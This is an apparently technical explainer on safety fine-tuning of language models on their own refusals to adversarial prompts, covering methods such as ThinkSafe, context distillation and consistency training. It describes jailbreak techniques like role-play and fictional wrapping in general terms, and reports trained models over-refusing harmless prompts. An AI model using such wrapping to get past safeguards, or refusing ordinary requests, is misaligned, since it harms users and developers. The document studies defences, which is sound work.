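# Fine-tuning a language model on its own safe responses to adversarial prompts, and how far the protection extends

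## What the training consists of and the terms it uses

Companies that build chat assistants train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as planning a fraud or making a weapon. A model that declines such a request when a user asks outright may still answer it when the user surrounds it with other text, such as a role for the model to play or a fictional setting. One way to close these gaps is to collect the model's own safe answers to these prompts and train it further on them. A language model picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that sometimes gets a harmful answer will usually get a safe one at other times.

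The *target model* is the model that undergoes this training. An *adversarial prompt* is written by a person or program to get a harmful response from a model, and an *attacker* is a model or search procedure that writes such prompts. A *plain request* asks directly for something harmful. Many adversarial prompts are *wrapped requests*, which add text around a plain request.

### One cycle

Developers give the target model adversarial prompts, sometimes adding a temporary instruction to refuse. A *judge*, usually a classifier, labels each answer safe or harmful. Developers then fine-tune the model on the safe answers, each paired with the prompt that produced it. One pass through these steps is a *round*, and some developers run several.

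*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild example. The prompt asks what questions people would ask their accountant if they wanted to skip paying tax. The target model replied that skipping tax is illegal, then listed questions about legal savings, such as which deductions apply. One scoring model gave the reply 0.91 for safety and another gave it 0.85 for helpfulness, both high enough for it to enter the training set. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to give this reply to the same question. Another prompt asked for a list of swear words, supposedly for parents. The model provided one, and that reply scored 0.02 for safety and was excluded. A flat refusal to write a tweet insulting a city's residents was also excluded, because it scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

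Other versions check only safety. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a single round on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small, freely downloadable chat model from Meta. They took 5,000 adversarial prompts from a public collection called WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each, and labeled every response safe or harmful by a vote of three classifiers. Just under half of the prompts (2,388) drew a mixture of safe and harmful responses. For each of these, they randomly picked one safe response to train on. Fine-tuning on half of the resulting prompt-response pairs reduced the share of test prompts that drew a harmful response from 11.5% to 2.1% or 3.1%, depending on which half they used.

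### What the fine-tuning step changes

*Supervised fine-tuning* shows a model a prompt together with a target response and adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

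where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the training pushes hardest on the tokens that the model found least likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this is the same loss developers use when they first train a model on large amounts of text. The main difference is that they leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. The model therefore gets practice at answering adversarial prompts and none at writing them.

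*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that reason at length before answering, and includes the judge's decision in the loss formula. It multiplies each response's loss by 1 if the judge accepts the response and by 0 if the judge rejects it, so rejected responses contribute nothing. The loss has no term that directly lowers the probability of harmful responses. They become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to one. The loss also includes only prompts from the training set. Any change in how the model responds to other prompts is a side effect of changing parameters that all prompts share, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the change will be good.

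### Attack success rate, judges and over-refusal

The usual measure of the result is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response the judge labels harmful. Some papers call it a violation rate, or report the remainder as a defence rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate that depends on which prompts the testers used, what counted as success, and the conditions under which the attack ran. One such condition is the number of attempts, which can change the rate greatly. Suppose each prompt draws a harmful response one time in ten. The rate is 10% with one attempt per prompt, but about 65% for the same model if the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success.

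The judge can be a person, a simple search for certain phrases, or another language model. Researchers mostly use language models because people are slow and expensive. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most plain refusals, the easy cases. The result is therefore evidence about how accurate judges are on doubtful responses, not on everything a model writes.

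Doubtful responses still matter here because the judge both filters the training responses and scores the test responses. If it wrongly passes a harmful response during filtering, the model trains on that response. If it makes the same mistake during testing, the measured attack success rate is too low. Lee and colleagues use one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, for both tasks, and Gupta and colleagues use the same three classifiers for both. Neither set-up can detect a kind of harm that its classifiers consistently miss.

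A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero, as Gupta and colleagues remark, but it is useless. Researchers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Attack success can fall sharply while over-refusal rises sharply. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model on its own refusals of requests for political manipulation. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%.

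### What "self-supervised" means here

Ge and colleagues called their version of this training "self-supervised fine-tuning". In machine learning, a self-supervised method gets its training targets from the data itself instead of from human annotators. The standard example is predicting the next word of an existing text. Here the training targets are the target model's own responses, so people don't have to write them.

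The training still relies heavily on people. Ge and colleagues started from about 2,400 prompts written by people and used scoring models as a substitute for human preferences. Irpan, Turner and colleagues call a related method "largely self-supervised" in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), and list what it needs from people: the plain requests, the ways of wrapping them, and the filters that pick out good behaviour.

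A less obvious human influence is the judge, whose categories determine what the training can count as harmful. López-Ávila and colleagues note that Llama-Guard-3's elections category covers false information about how voting works but not targeted political persuasion, so a developer could not train a model to refuse such persuasion by filtering with that judge alone. The method also relies on the target model's earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues assume that this training has left the model able to recognise harm, and they warn that the assumption may not hold for a model that never had safety training. The method is "self-supervised" in the sense that the model writes the responses itself, but people set the standard those responses must meet, through the judge and any earlier safety training.

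### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Developers can have people write the target responses. This gives developers control over the wording, but the work is slow. Irpan and colleagues observe that the responses also become outdated when a company changes its rules on what a model should answer, so further training on them pushes the model towards the old rules.

The safe responses can also come from a stronger model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 adversarial prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. On a separate multilingual test, all three gave harmful responses more often than before. The largest rise was in Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT, from 5.0% to 21.6%, while the smallest, 1.4 percentage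 points, was small enough to be noise. The study compared the models with their versions before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether the increase came from using another model's responses or from something else about the data.

López-Ávila and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the responses' source. Like many developers, they mix harmless prompts into the training to limit over-refusal. When they replaced another model's answers to those prompts with checked answers from the target model, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that take images as well as text. Training on an outside model's responses made attacks fail more often, but it also raised over-refusal and moved the model's parameters far from their starting values. Irpan and colleagues, however, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of the harmless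 prompts in one test after training on responses from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, than after training on its own. They suspect that the older model was not outdated enough to do damage. A model's own responses look like the better default, though probably not in every case.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own outputs but uses them differently. It keeps sampling new responses as the model changes, and it makes low-scoring responses less likely. Fine-tuning on filtered responses can gather all its data before training starts, and it drops the bad responses. The textbook's name for this general procedure is rejection sampling. It takes much less computing time. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues needed about 3 hours, including data generation, against 21.3 hours for a standard reinforcement learning method. Their method also did better on a combined score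 for harmful responses and over-refusal, where lower is better (29.65% against 37.0%). Reinforcement learning did slightly better on reasoning tests (45.7% against 43.97%).

### Resisting the training prompts and resisting others

After fine-tuning, a model can be tested on the adversarial prompts it trained on and on prompts it did not train on. Resisting the training prompts is the lesser achievement, because the loss applies directly to them and the model could succeed by learning those particular prompts. Protection in use depends on the other prompts, since attackers are not limited to the training set. But "other prompts" can mean at least three things, and a good result on one may be weak evidence about another.

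It can mean new prompts from the same source. Every source has a *prompt distribution*, the kinds of prompt it produces and how often it produces each. Researchers keep some of its prompts out of training and test on these *held-out prompts*. The fall from 11.5% to between 2% and 3% that Gupta and colleagues measured is this kind of result, because the training and test prompts both came from WildJailbreak. It rules out plain memorisation but does not show that the model has learned to recognise harm, since prompts from one source share a style and the model may be reacting to that style. Gupta and colleagues have evidence that this happened. In the run that reached 2.1%, refusals of harmless prompts written in the same role-play style rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. A model that relied on style alone would have no basis for refusing a harmful request written in a different style.

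It can also mean a different kind of attack. A developer might train on role-play prompts and test on requests in another language, or on prompts containing strings of characters found by automated search. Such a test is informative only if the kinds of attack used in training are kept separate from the new ones. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of wrappings, only some of which were included in training, so their average doesn't show how much of the protection extended to the new ones.

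It can also mean an attacker that adapts to the fine-tuned model. A fixed set of test prompts, however varied, contains only what its makers thought of before they saw that model. In a *re-run attack*, the attacker searches again from scratch against the fine-tuned model, and can drop what no longer works and build on what still does. A low attack success rate on fixed prompts therefore sets no upper bound on the success rate of a re-run attack.

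## Getting safe responses from the target model

To get safe responses to adversarial prompts for training, developers can sample many responses and keep the safe ones, add an instruction that makes safe responses more likely, or have the model rewrite a harmful response to make it safe. They can also reuse the model's response to the plain version of the request, a method covered in a later section.

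### Sampling and filtering

The simplest way to get safe responses is to sample from the target model on the unmodified adversarial prompt and keep the responses that the judge accepts. The number of samples needed depends on the *acceptance rate*, the probability that a response sampled for a given prompt passes the judge. At an acceptance rate of 20%, five samples include at least one safe response about two-thirds of the time. At 1%, a developer needs an average of 100 samples for each safe response, and some prompts will yield none within any reasonable number of samples.

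Strong attacks can push the rate of safe responses close to zero. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this in models that reason step by step about images and text. Partway through an attacked response, they sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step, and even the safest scored below their safety threshold. When they first inserted the words "Wait, think safely", two candidates were enough to reach it. The models could still produce safe steps, but the attack had made them very rare. Their method steers the model while it answers and doesn't change its parameters, but the result matters for training because it suggests that a few added words can produce safe responses that plain sampling would almost never find.

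### Adding a refusal instruction and removing it for training

A *refusal instruction* is text telling the model to refuse. Developers add it to the adversarial prompt when they sample the response, then fine-tune the model on that response paired with the original prompt, without the instruction. The model learns to respond to the original prompt as it did with the instruction.

The technique goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, who called it *context distillation*. They had written a 4,600-word prompt made up of fictional conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which got a plain language model to behave like one. The prompt took up space in the model's input and cost computation every time, so they trained its effect into the parameters. Their loss was

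loss = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as p gives less probability to the things q produces.

Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have had a different effect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 in its input, which predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not immediately predict 64, though it quickly picks up the pattern if someone continues the sequence. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the prompt were in its input. It seems to lose little, since human raters preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one only about 53%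 of the time.

Meta later used context distillation for safety in *Llama 2* (2023). It put sentences such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts, then fine-tuned the model on its own safe answers with those sentences removed from the prompts. Doing the same with ordinary prompts caused false refusals, so Meta used only adversarial ones. Even then, when the original answer was already good, the new one tended to be vaguer and full of generic concerns, so Meta kept a new answer only if a safety reward model scored it above the original.

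The wording of the instruction matters. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure an instruction by its *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which adding it turns an unsafe response into a safe one. They trained three models with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. Within each model, a higher flip rate went with fewer harmful responses after training, a perfect rank correlation. Three points would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so the agreement across models is better evidence than the correlation within any one of them. Simple instructions may be enough. Lee and colleagues found that bluntly telling the model that the prompt is harmful and ordering it to refuse worked about equally well before or after the prompt. Asking the model to evaluate the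 risks or examine the user's intent worked less well.

A blunt instruction of this kind lets the model refuse without recognising any harm, but training on those refusals doesn't necessarily produce a model that refuses everything. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a version of the model steered towards refusal turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet the model trained to imitate it did not over-refuse.

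### Having the model revise its answer

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) start from harmful answers and have a model correct them. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. The researchers ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against doing it. For training, they pair the new version with the original request and leave out everything in between.

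They did this for 182,831 prompts. People had written about 42,500 of them, and a language model had written the rest. They revised the response to each prompt four times, each time using one of 16 written principles picked at random. Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues then used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which improved it considerably.

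The critique was mostly unnecessary in large models. Asking directly for a rewrite gave answers that scored about as well for harmlessness, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from a second attempt under an explicit instruction, which makes self-revision similar to the refusal instruction. One practical difference is that the revised answers were rarely evasive. The procedure was also not quite self-training, because an assistant already trained to be helpful wrote the revisions, while the researchers fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained on general text.

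### Where the learning signal comes from

When a model is trained on text it wrote itself, it learns from the selection of that text, and a short derivation shows how.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to a certain prompt. Fine-tuning on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇log p(y), the gradient, along which log p(y) rises fastest. If y is a fresh, unfiltered sample from the model, the average direction is

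Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the rule ∇log p = ∇p / p. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists this standard result among the basic properties of such gradients. Any batch of samples will still move the parameters a little, but at the start of training these movements cancel on average.

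Now suppose that a judge accepts only the responses in some set S. The acceptance rate α is the sum of p(y) over S, and an accepted response y turns up with probability p(y)/α. The average direction becomes

Σ (p(y)/α) ∇log p(y) = (1/α) Σ ∇p(y) = ∇α / α = ∇log α,

where the sums run over S only. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for any task where an answer either passes or fails. Fine-tuning on filtered responses therefore starts by raising the logarithm of the acceptance rate. If the model already answers a prompt safely every time, α is at its maximum, the gradient is zero, and the prompt teaches nothing.

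In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of a safe response, the derivative of log α with respect to that parameter is 1 − α, where α is the acceptance rate. The average gradient from an accepted response is therefore 0.8 when the acceptance rate is 20%, but only 0.01 when it is 99%.

This is the push per accepted response, and the sampling procedure determines how many accepted responses each prompt yields. Suppose a developer draws one response per prompt and discards it if it fails. A prompt with a 20% acceptance rate then yields a training example only a fifth of the time, so its expected push falls from 0.8 to 0.16. Gupta and colleagues drew 64 samples per prompt. With that many, nearly every prompt at that rate yields a safe response, so the hard prompts get their full weight.

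The identities are exact only for the first update. After that, the stored responses no longer match what the model would produce, and training pulls the model towards a fixed target, the distribution of accepted responses from the starting model. In addition, responses sampled with a refusal instruction come from a different distribution than responses to the bare prompt, so they carry a learning signal even without a filter. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, most of the signal on harmful prompts probably came from the instruction, since the judge rejected only 0.16% of the responses Qwen3-8B gave to these prompts with the instruction, and 4.84% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

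### How ThinkSafe works and why it uses the model's own responses

ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, combines a refusal instruction with a filter. López-Ávila and colleagues used it as their reference recipe. The prompts come from SafeChain, a public dataset that includes both harmful and harmless ones. For each harmful prompt, a frozen copy of the starting model gets the refusal instruction and writes one response, including its reasoning. For each harmless prompt, it writes a response without the instruction. Llama-Guard-3 filters both sets of responses, and the target model trains on what remains for three passes, with the instruction removed. Because the copy is frozen, developers need to generate the data only once.

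The argument for using the model's own responses is about how far training has to move the model. Let p be the starting model's distribution over responses to one prompt, and p⁺ the distribution of its accepted responses, so that p⁺(y) = p(y)/α for every accepted y. Let r be any other target that contains only accepted responses, for example one from a teacher model. Lee and colleagues show that

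KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

To prove this, note that p equals α times p⁺ on accepted responses, so log(r/p) equals log(r/p⁺) − log α. Averaging over r gives KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖p⁺) − log α. The term −log α is the same for every target, and is the smallest divergence from the model that a target can have if it never gives a rejected response. The other term, KL(r‖p⁺), is zero only when r is p⁺. Therefore, among all targets that the judge would fully accept, the model's own filtered distribution is uniquely the closest to the model, which mathematicians call a projection.

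Consider a prompt with three possible responses. The model gives a harmful one with probability 0.80, a refusal with an explanation with probability 0.15, and a flat refusal with probability 0.05. The acceptance rate is 0.20, and filtering leaves the two refusals with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Moving the model to this target costs −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Now suppose that a teacher model also gives only these two refusals but prefers the flat one, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The extra cost is

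0.25 log(0.25/0.75) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.25) = 0.55 nats,

for a total of 2.16. The judge would score both targets as perfectly safe. The additional 0.55 nats pay only for changing which refusal the model prefers.

The refusal instruction can also change the balance between safe responses, so a high acceptance rate does not guarantee a target close to the model. If the instruction in the example changed the three probabilities to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, the accepted responses would split 0.67 to 0.33, only 0.02 nats from the model's own filtered distribution. Another instruction might change the probabilities to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. It would get a safe response 98% of the time, but nearly always the flat refusal, and the accepted responses would be 1.01 nats from the filtered distribution, almost twice as far as the teacher's.

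Lee and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts, G_h and G_b the teacher's average extra cost on harmful and harmless prompts, and H the average extra cost of the instruction. ThinkSafe's targets are closer to the model than the teacher's, on average over all prompts, exactly when

(1 − λ) G_b + λ G_h > λ H.

ThinkSafe's targets don't diverge from the model's own responses on harmless prompts, because the model answers those without the instruction. If half the prompts were harmful and the model got the bad instruction above, ThinkSafe's targets would still be closer to the model overall than the teacher's, as long as the teacher's divergence on harmless prompts averaged more than 0.46 nats. That seems likely for long responses, where small differences in wording between two models add up over hundreds of tokens.

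As indirect evidence, ThinkSafe reports the perplexity of each training set, which is the exponential of the average loss per token under the starting model. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples whose responses come from a larger model. Part of this gap may come from the sampling settings, which lower perplexity by favouring likely words.

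Staying close to the starting model gives reason to expect that the fine-tuned model will keep its other abilities, but Lee and colleagues say that closeness alone does not determine performance. They also derive a safety guarantee: if the fine-tuned model is within δ nats of its target on some prompt, its chance of giving a rejected response to that prompt is at most 1 − e^(−δ). This bound is weak for long responses. A gap of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives a δ of 5 and a bound of 99.3%, so the evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

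### Measured results

Lee and colleagues summarise safety as the average of four percentages, where lower is better. Three are the rates of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, all public collections of harmful prompts. The fourth is the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests. All figures below are percentages.

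| Model and training | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Safety average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 19.57 | 76.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 9.14 | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 4.50 | 78.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 24.42 | 1.28 | 29.25 | 6.80 | 15.44 | 78.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, before | 52.33 | 53.99 | 49.70 | 0.40 | 39.11 | 67.68 |
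| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ThinkSafe | 27.08 | 26.52 | 21.15 | 1.60 | 19.09 | 67.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 | 21.26 | 3.51 | 17.60 | 12.00 | 13.59 | 64.51 |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut the safety average, where lower is safer, from 19.6% to 4.5% with almost no increase in over-refusal and no loss in reasoning. Results were similar for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Smaller Qwen3 models improved by slightly more points, but they were less safe both before and after training. Qwen3-0.6B's safety average fell from 48.22% to 29.65%, and the model still gave harmful responses to 40% of HarmBench prompts. The SafeChain prompts come from WildJailbreak, so the WildJailbreak figures mostly measure protection against new prompts from the same source.

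Whether the refusals included reasoning also mattered. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's safety average worsened from 19.1% to 33.7% (lower is better). On Qwen3-0.6B, the same change slightly improved the safety average, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but lowered the reasoning score by two points.

To test the effect of the refusal instruction, they also trained on responses sampled without it. Following an earlier protocol, they sampled five responses per prompt, kept the prompt only if all five were safe, and trained on one of them. Qwen3-8B's safety average, where lower is safer, got slightly worse, rising from 19.6% to 21.3%.

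The all-five rule explains much of this failure. A prompt with acceptance rate α passes the rule with probability α⁵, which strongly favours prompts that the model already handles well and therefore has the least to learn from. The table compares this rule with one that keeps any prompt with at least one safe response. It also gives the average push per accepted response from the one-parameter calculation above.

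| Acceptance rate | Kept if all five are safe | Kept if at least one is safe | Push per accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.01 |

Under the all-five rule, a prompt that the model answers safely 99% of the time is about 3,000 times as likely to enter the training set as one that it answers safely 20% of the time. The comparison between 21.3% and 4.5% is therefore evidence against this rule more than against sampling and filtering in general. Gupta and colleagues also used no refusal instruction, but they kept only the prompts with mixed results, and attack success fell sharply. A fair test of the instruction would compare it with a filter like theirs, on the same model and prompts.

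### The model's own responses against another model's

ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of the seven models in the main comparison. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 averaged 13.59% and ThinkSafe 19.09% (lower is better). This average understates STAR-1's advantage in preventing harm because it also counts over-refusal, which was more common with STAR-1. On the three harm tests alone, STAR-1 averaged 14.1% and ThinkSafe 24.9%. However, STAR-1 refused 12% of XSTest prompts and lost about three points on reasoning.

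When this model was given the refusal instruction, the judge rejected only 0.48% of its responses to harmful prompts, so it could refuse when told to. This figure doesn't support the idea that the model needed a teacher because it had too little ability to refuse. STAR-1 also uses different, more carefully selected prompts, and its teacher refers to explicit safety policies in its reasoning. Any of these differences could explain the result.

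A cleaner test keeps the prompts and method the same and changes only the model that writes the responses. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each generate data with a refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. The DeepSeek model's safety average, where lower is better, fell by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 after training on its own data. Both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on the DeepSeek model's responses, but only half a point after training on its own. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with models of seven and eight billion parameters.

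These results suggest that self-generated responses help mainly by preserving the model's other abilities. Training on them does not consistently make the model safer than training on another model's responses, and a developer who cares only about refusals might do better with responses from a good teacher model. This fits the theory, which is about distance from the starting model and treats every fully accepted target as equally safe.

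### Fixed responses against responses sampled during training

ThinkSafe's training set stays the same while the model changes. Lee and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning and with another online method, *on-policy self-distillation*. Online methods keep sampling from the current model. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes a response without the refusal instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model, which is given the instruction, then produces its own probabilities for each next token in that response, and training moves the model's probabilities towards those. This corrects the model at points that it actually reaches but that a fixed set of safe responses never covers, including partway through a harmful answer.

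On Qwen3-0.6B, this method had a safety average of 28.9% (lower is safer) and a reasoning score of 45.7%, compared with 29.65% and 43.97% for ThinkSafe. It took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three. A variant of ThinkSafe was safer than both, with a safety average of 26.4% and a reasoning score of 45.5%, and took under three and a half hours. On harmless prompts, the variant trains the model to match the starting model's full next-token probabilities rather than just the sampled words.

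Fu and colleagues are more favourable to online training. They compared their version of on-policy self-distillation with ThinkSafe on five models, using the same source of prompts. They updated all parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained only a small set of added parameters. Fu and colleagues' version gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. The largest gains were on small models, with 8.85 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B.

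Their explanation is that the first few tokens of a response largely determine whether the model helps or refuses. They compared Qwen3-0.6B's next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful prompts. The differences were largest in the first 10 tokens, faded after about 30, and were concentrated on openers such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary fine-tuning weights every response token equally in the loss, so most of the loss comes from tokens that have little to do with whether the model refuses. After ThinkSafe training, the model's probabilities for the early tokens still differed clearly from those of the model given the safety instruction.

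The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in more than when the responses were sampled. Fu and colleagues searched 30 candidate instructions for the one with the highest flip rate, and they report that simple refusal instructions often fail in on-policy self-distillation. Lee and colleagues used a simple one. Fu and colleagues also describe their ThinkSafe baseline as a faithful reproduction of the original, so it may not have used the better instruction, and some of the reported gain could come from that difference. For a developer with limited computing time, fixed responses remain a reasonable choice, and searching for a better instruction takes little computing time because it needs no training.

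### What the model and the judge must already get right

These methods increase the probability of responses that the model can already produce. They may elicit few refusals from a model without earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a model may first need responses from a teacher, or reinforcement learning with a safety reward.

A model that can refuse on instruction also won't necessarily refuse by default after training on the resulting responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B gave acceptable responses to 87% of harmful prompts when it had the instruction. After training on those responses, it still answered 74% of StrongReject prompts harmfully, down from 82%. The high acceptance rate did not predict how little the training would help.

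The judge's mistakes are a more serious problem, because filtering amplifies them. In the earlier example, 80% of responses were harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one kind of harmful response, which makes up 5% of all responses. The judge then accepts 25% of responses, and each accepted response becomes four times as likely in the target, so the harmful kind it misses rises from 5% to 20%. The true rate of harmful responses still falls from 80% to 20%, but as measured by the same judge, it falls from 75% to zero. Further training with that judge cannot remove the remaining harmful responses, because every response in the target already passes.

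*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a model which exactly imitates its own successes cannot have a lower success rate afterward. The guarantee applies to success as the developer defines it. Russo warns that a substitute criterion can produce larger gains while leading away from the real aim. An automatic judge is such a substitute.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the filter with a classifier called WildGuard, Qwen3-8B's safety average barely changed, from 4.50% to 5.05%. This is only weak evidence that the judge's errors have little effect. The original filter had removed almost nothing from that model's data, so replacing it could not change much, and Llama-Guard-3 still scored the three harm tests.

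## Training on the model's response to the plain request

A strong attack can make safe responses to a wrapped request too rare to sample, yet the same model may refuse the plain request almost every time. *Consistency training* uses the model's safe response to the plain request. Suppose a model refuses to write a script for a phishing scam but writes one when the user presents it as a scene for a film. Developers record the refusal and fine-tune the model to give it in reply to the film version too. As with a refusal instruction, they generate the response under one prompt and train on it under another, but here they get the refusal by removing the film framing rather than adding an instruction.

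### Bias-augmented consistency training

The method was first developed to reduce biased reasoning. A user who hints at a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can lead a model to choose that answer and write a justification for it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to respond to the question with the hint as it had responded to the same question without the hint. This *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) uses the model's own responses, so it doesn't need correct answers. Training against one kind of bias also reduced biased reasoning of eight kinds not included in the training. BCT needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which sometimes doesn't exist. For example, every multiple-choice question lists its options in some order, so BCT cannot directly target a preference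 for options in a certain position.

Irpan and colleagues apply BCT to jailbreaks, their term for wrapped requests that succeed, in five steps:

1. Take harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the plain requests.
2. Wrap each one in several ways, for example by giving the model a role to play, adding text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones.
3. Sample the target model's responses to the plain and wrapped versions.
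4. Keep a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the wrapped one.
5. Fine-tune the model for one pass over the remaining pairs, with the wrapped request as the prompt and the refusal of the plain request as the target.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, except that the response comes from a different prompt:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y a sample from p₀( · | plain request)

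where p₀ is the starting model and p the model in training. Because y comes from the plain prompt's distribution, the earlier result that a model's own filtered responses are the closest safe target does not strictly apply.

The filter in step 4 left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused before training. It kept a pair only if the model refused the plain version, which keeps harmful responses out of the targets, and answered the wrapped version, which removes prompts that the model already handles. The filter also limits the method's aim, since a model that treated every wrapped request exactly like the plain one would still answer any plain request that it answered before.

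### Matching activations and training on preferences

BCT trains the words of the response. Irpan and colleagues also introduced *activation consistency training* (ACT), which trains the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. For every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer updates in turn. ACT pushes these numbers towards the values they take on the plain request:

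loss = average over t and l of ‖ hₜ,ₗ(wrapped request) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(plain request) ‖²

Here hₜ,ₗ is the residual stream at token position t after layer l in the model being trained, and h⁰ₜ,ₗ is the same quantity in the starting model, which stays fixed. The loss does not use any response. It covers every layer but only the tokens in the two prompts' shared ending, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. If the wrapping adds text after the request, the shared ending may contain little more than the markers that close the user's turn.

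The idea for ACT came from a test on Gemma 2 2B. Irpan and colleagues gave the model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Replacing the activations in a single layer achieved only 65%, which is why ACT trains all layers.

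Their third method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses the same pairs but keeps both responses. For a wrapped request x, the preferred response y⁺ is the model's response to the plain version, and the rejected response y⁻ is its response to x itself. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the starting model anchors the result. Unlike BCT's loss, this one has a term that pushes directly against the harmful response.

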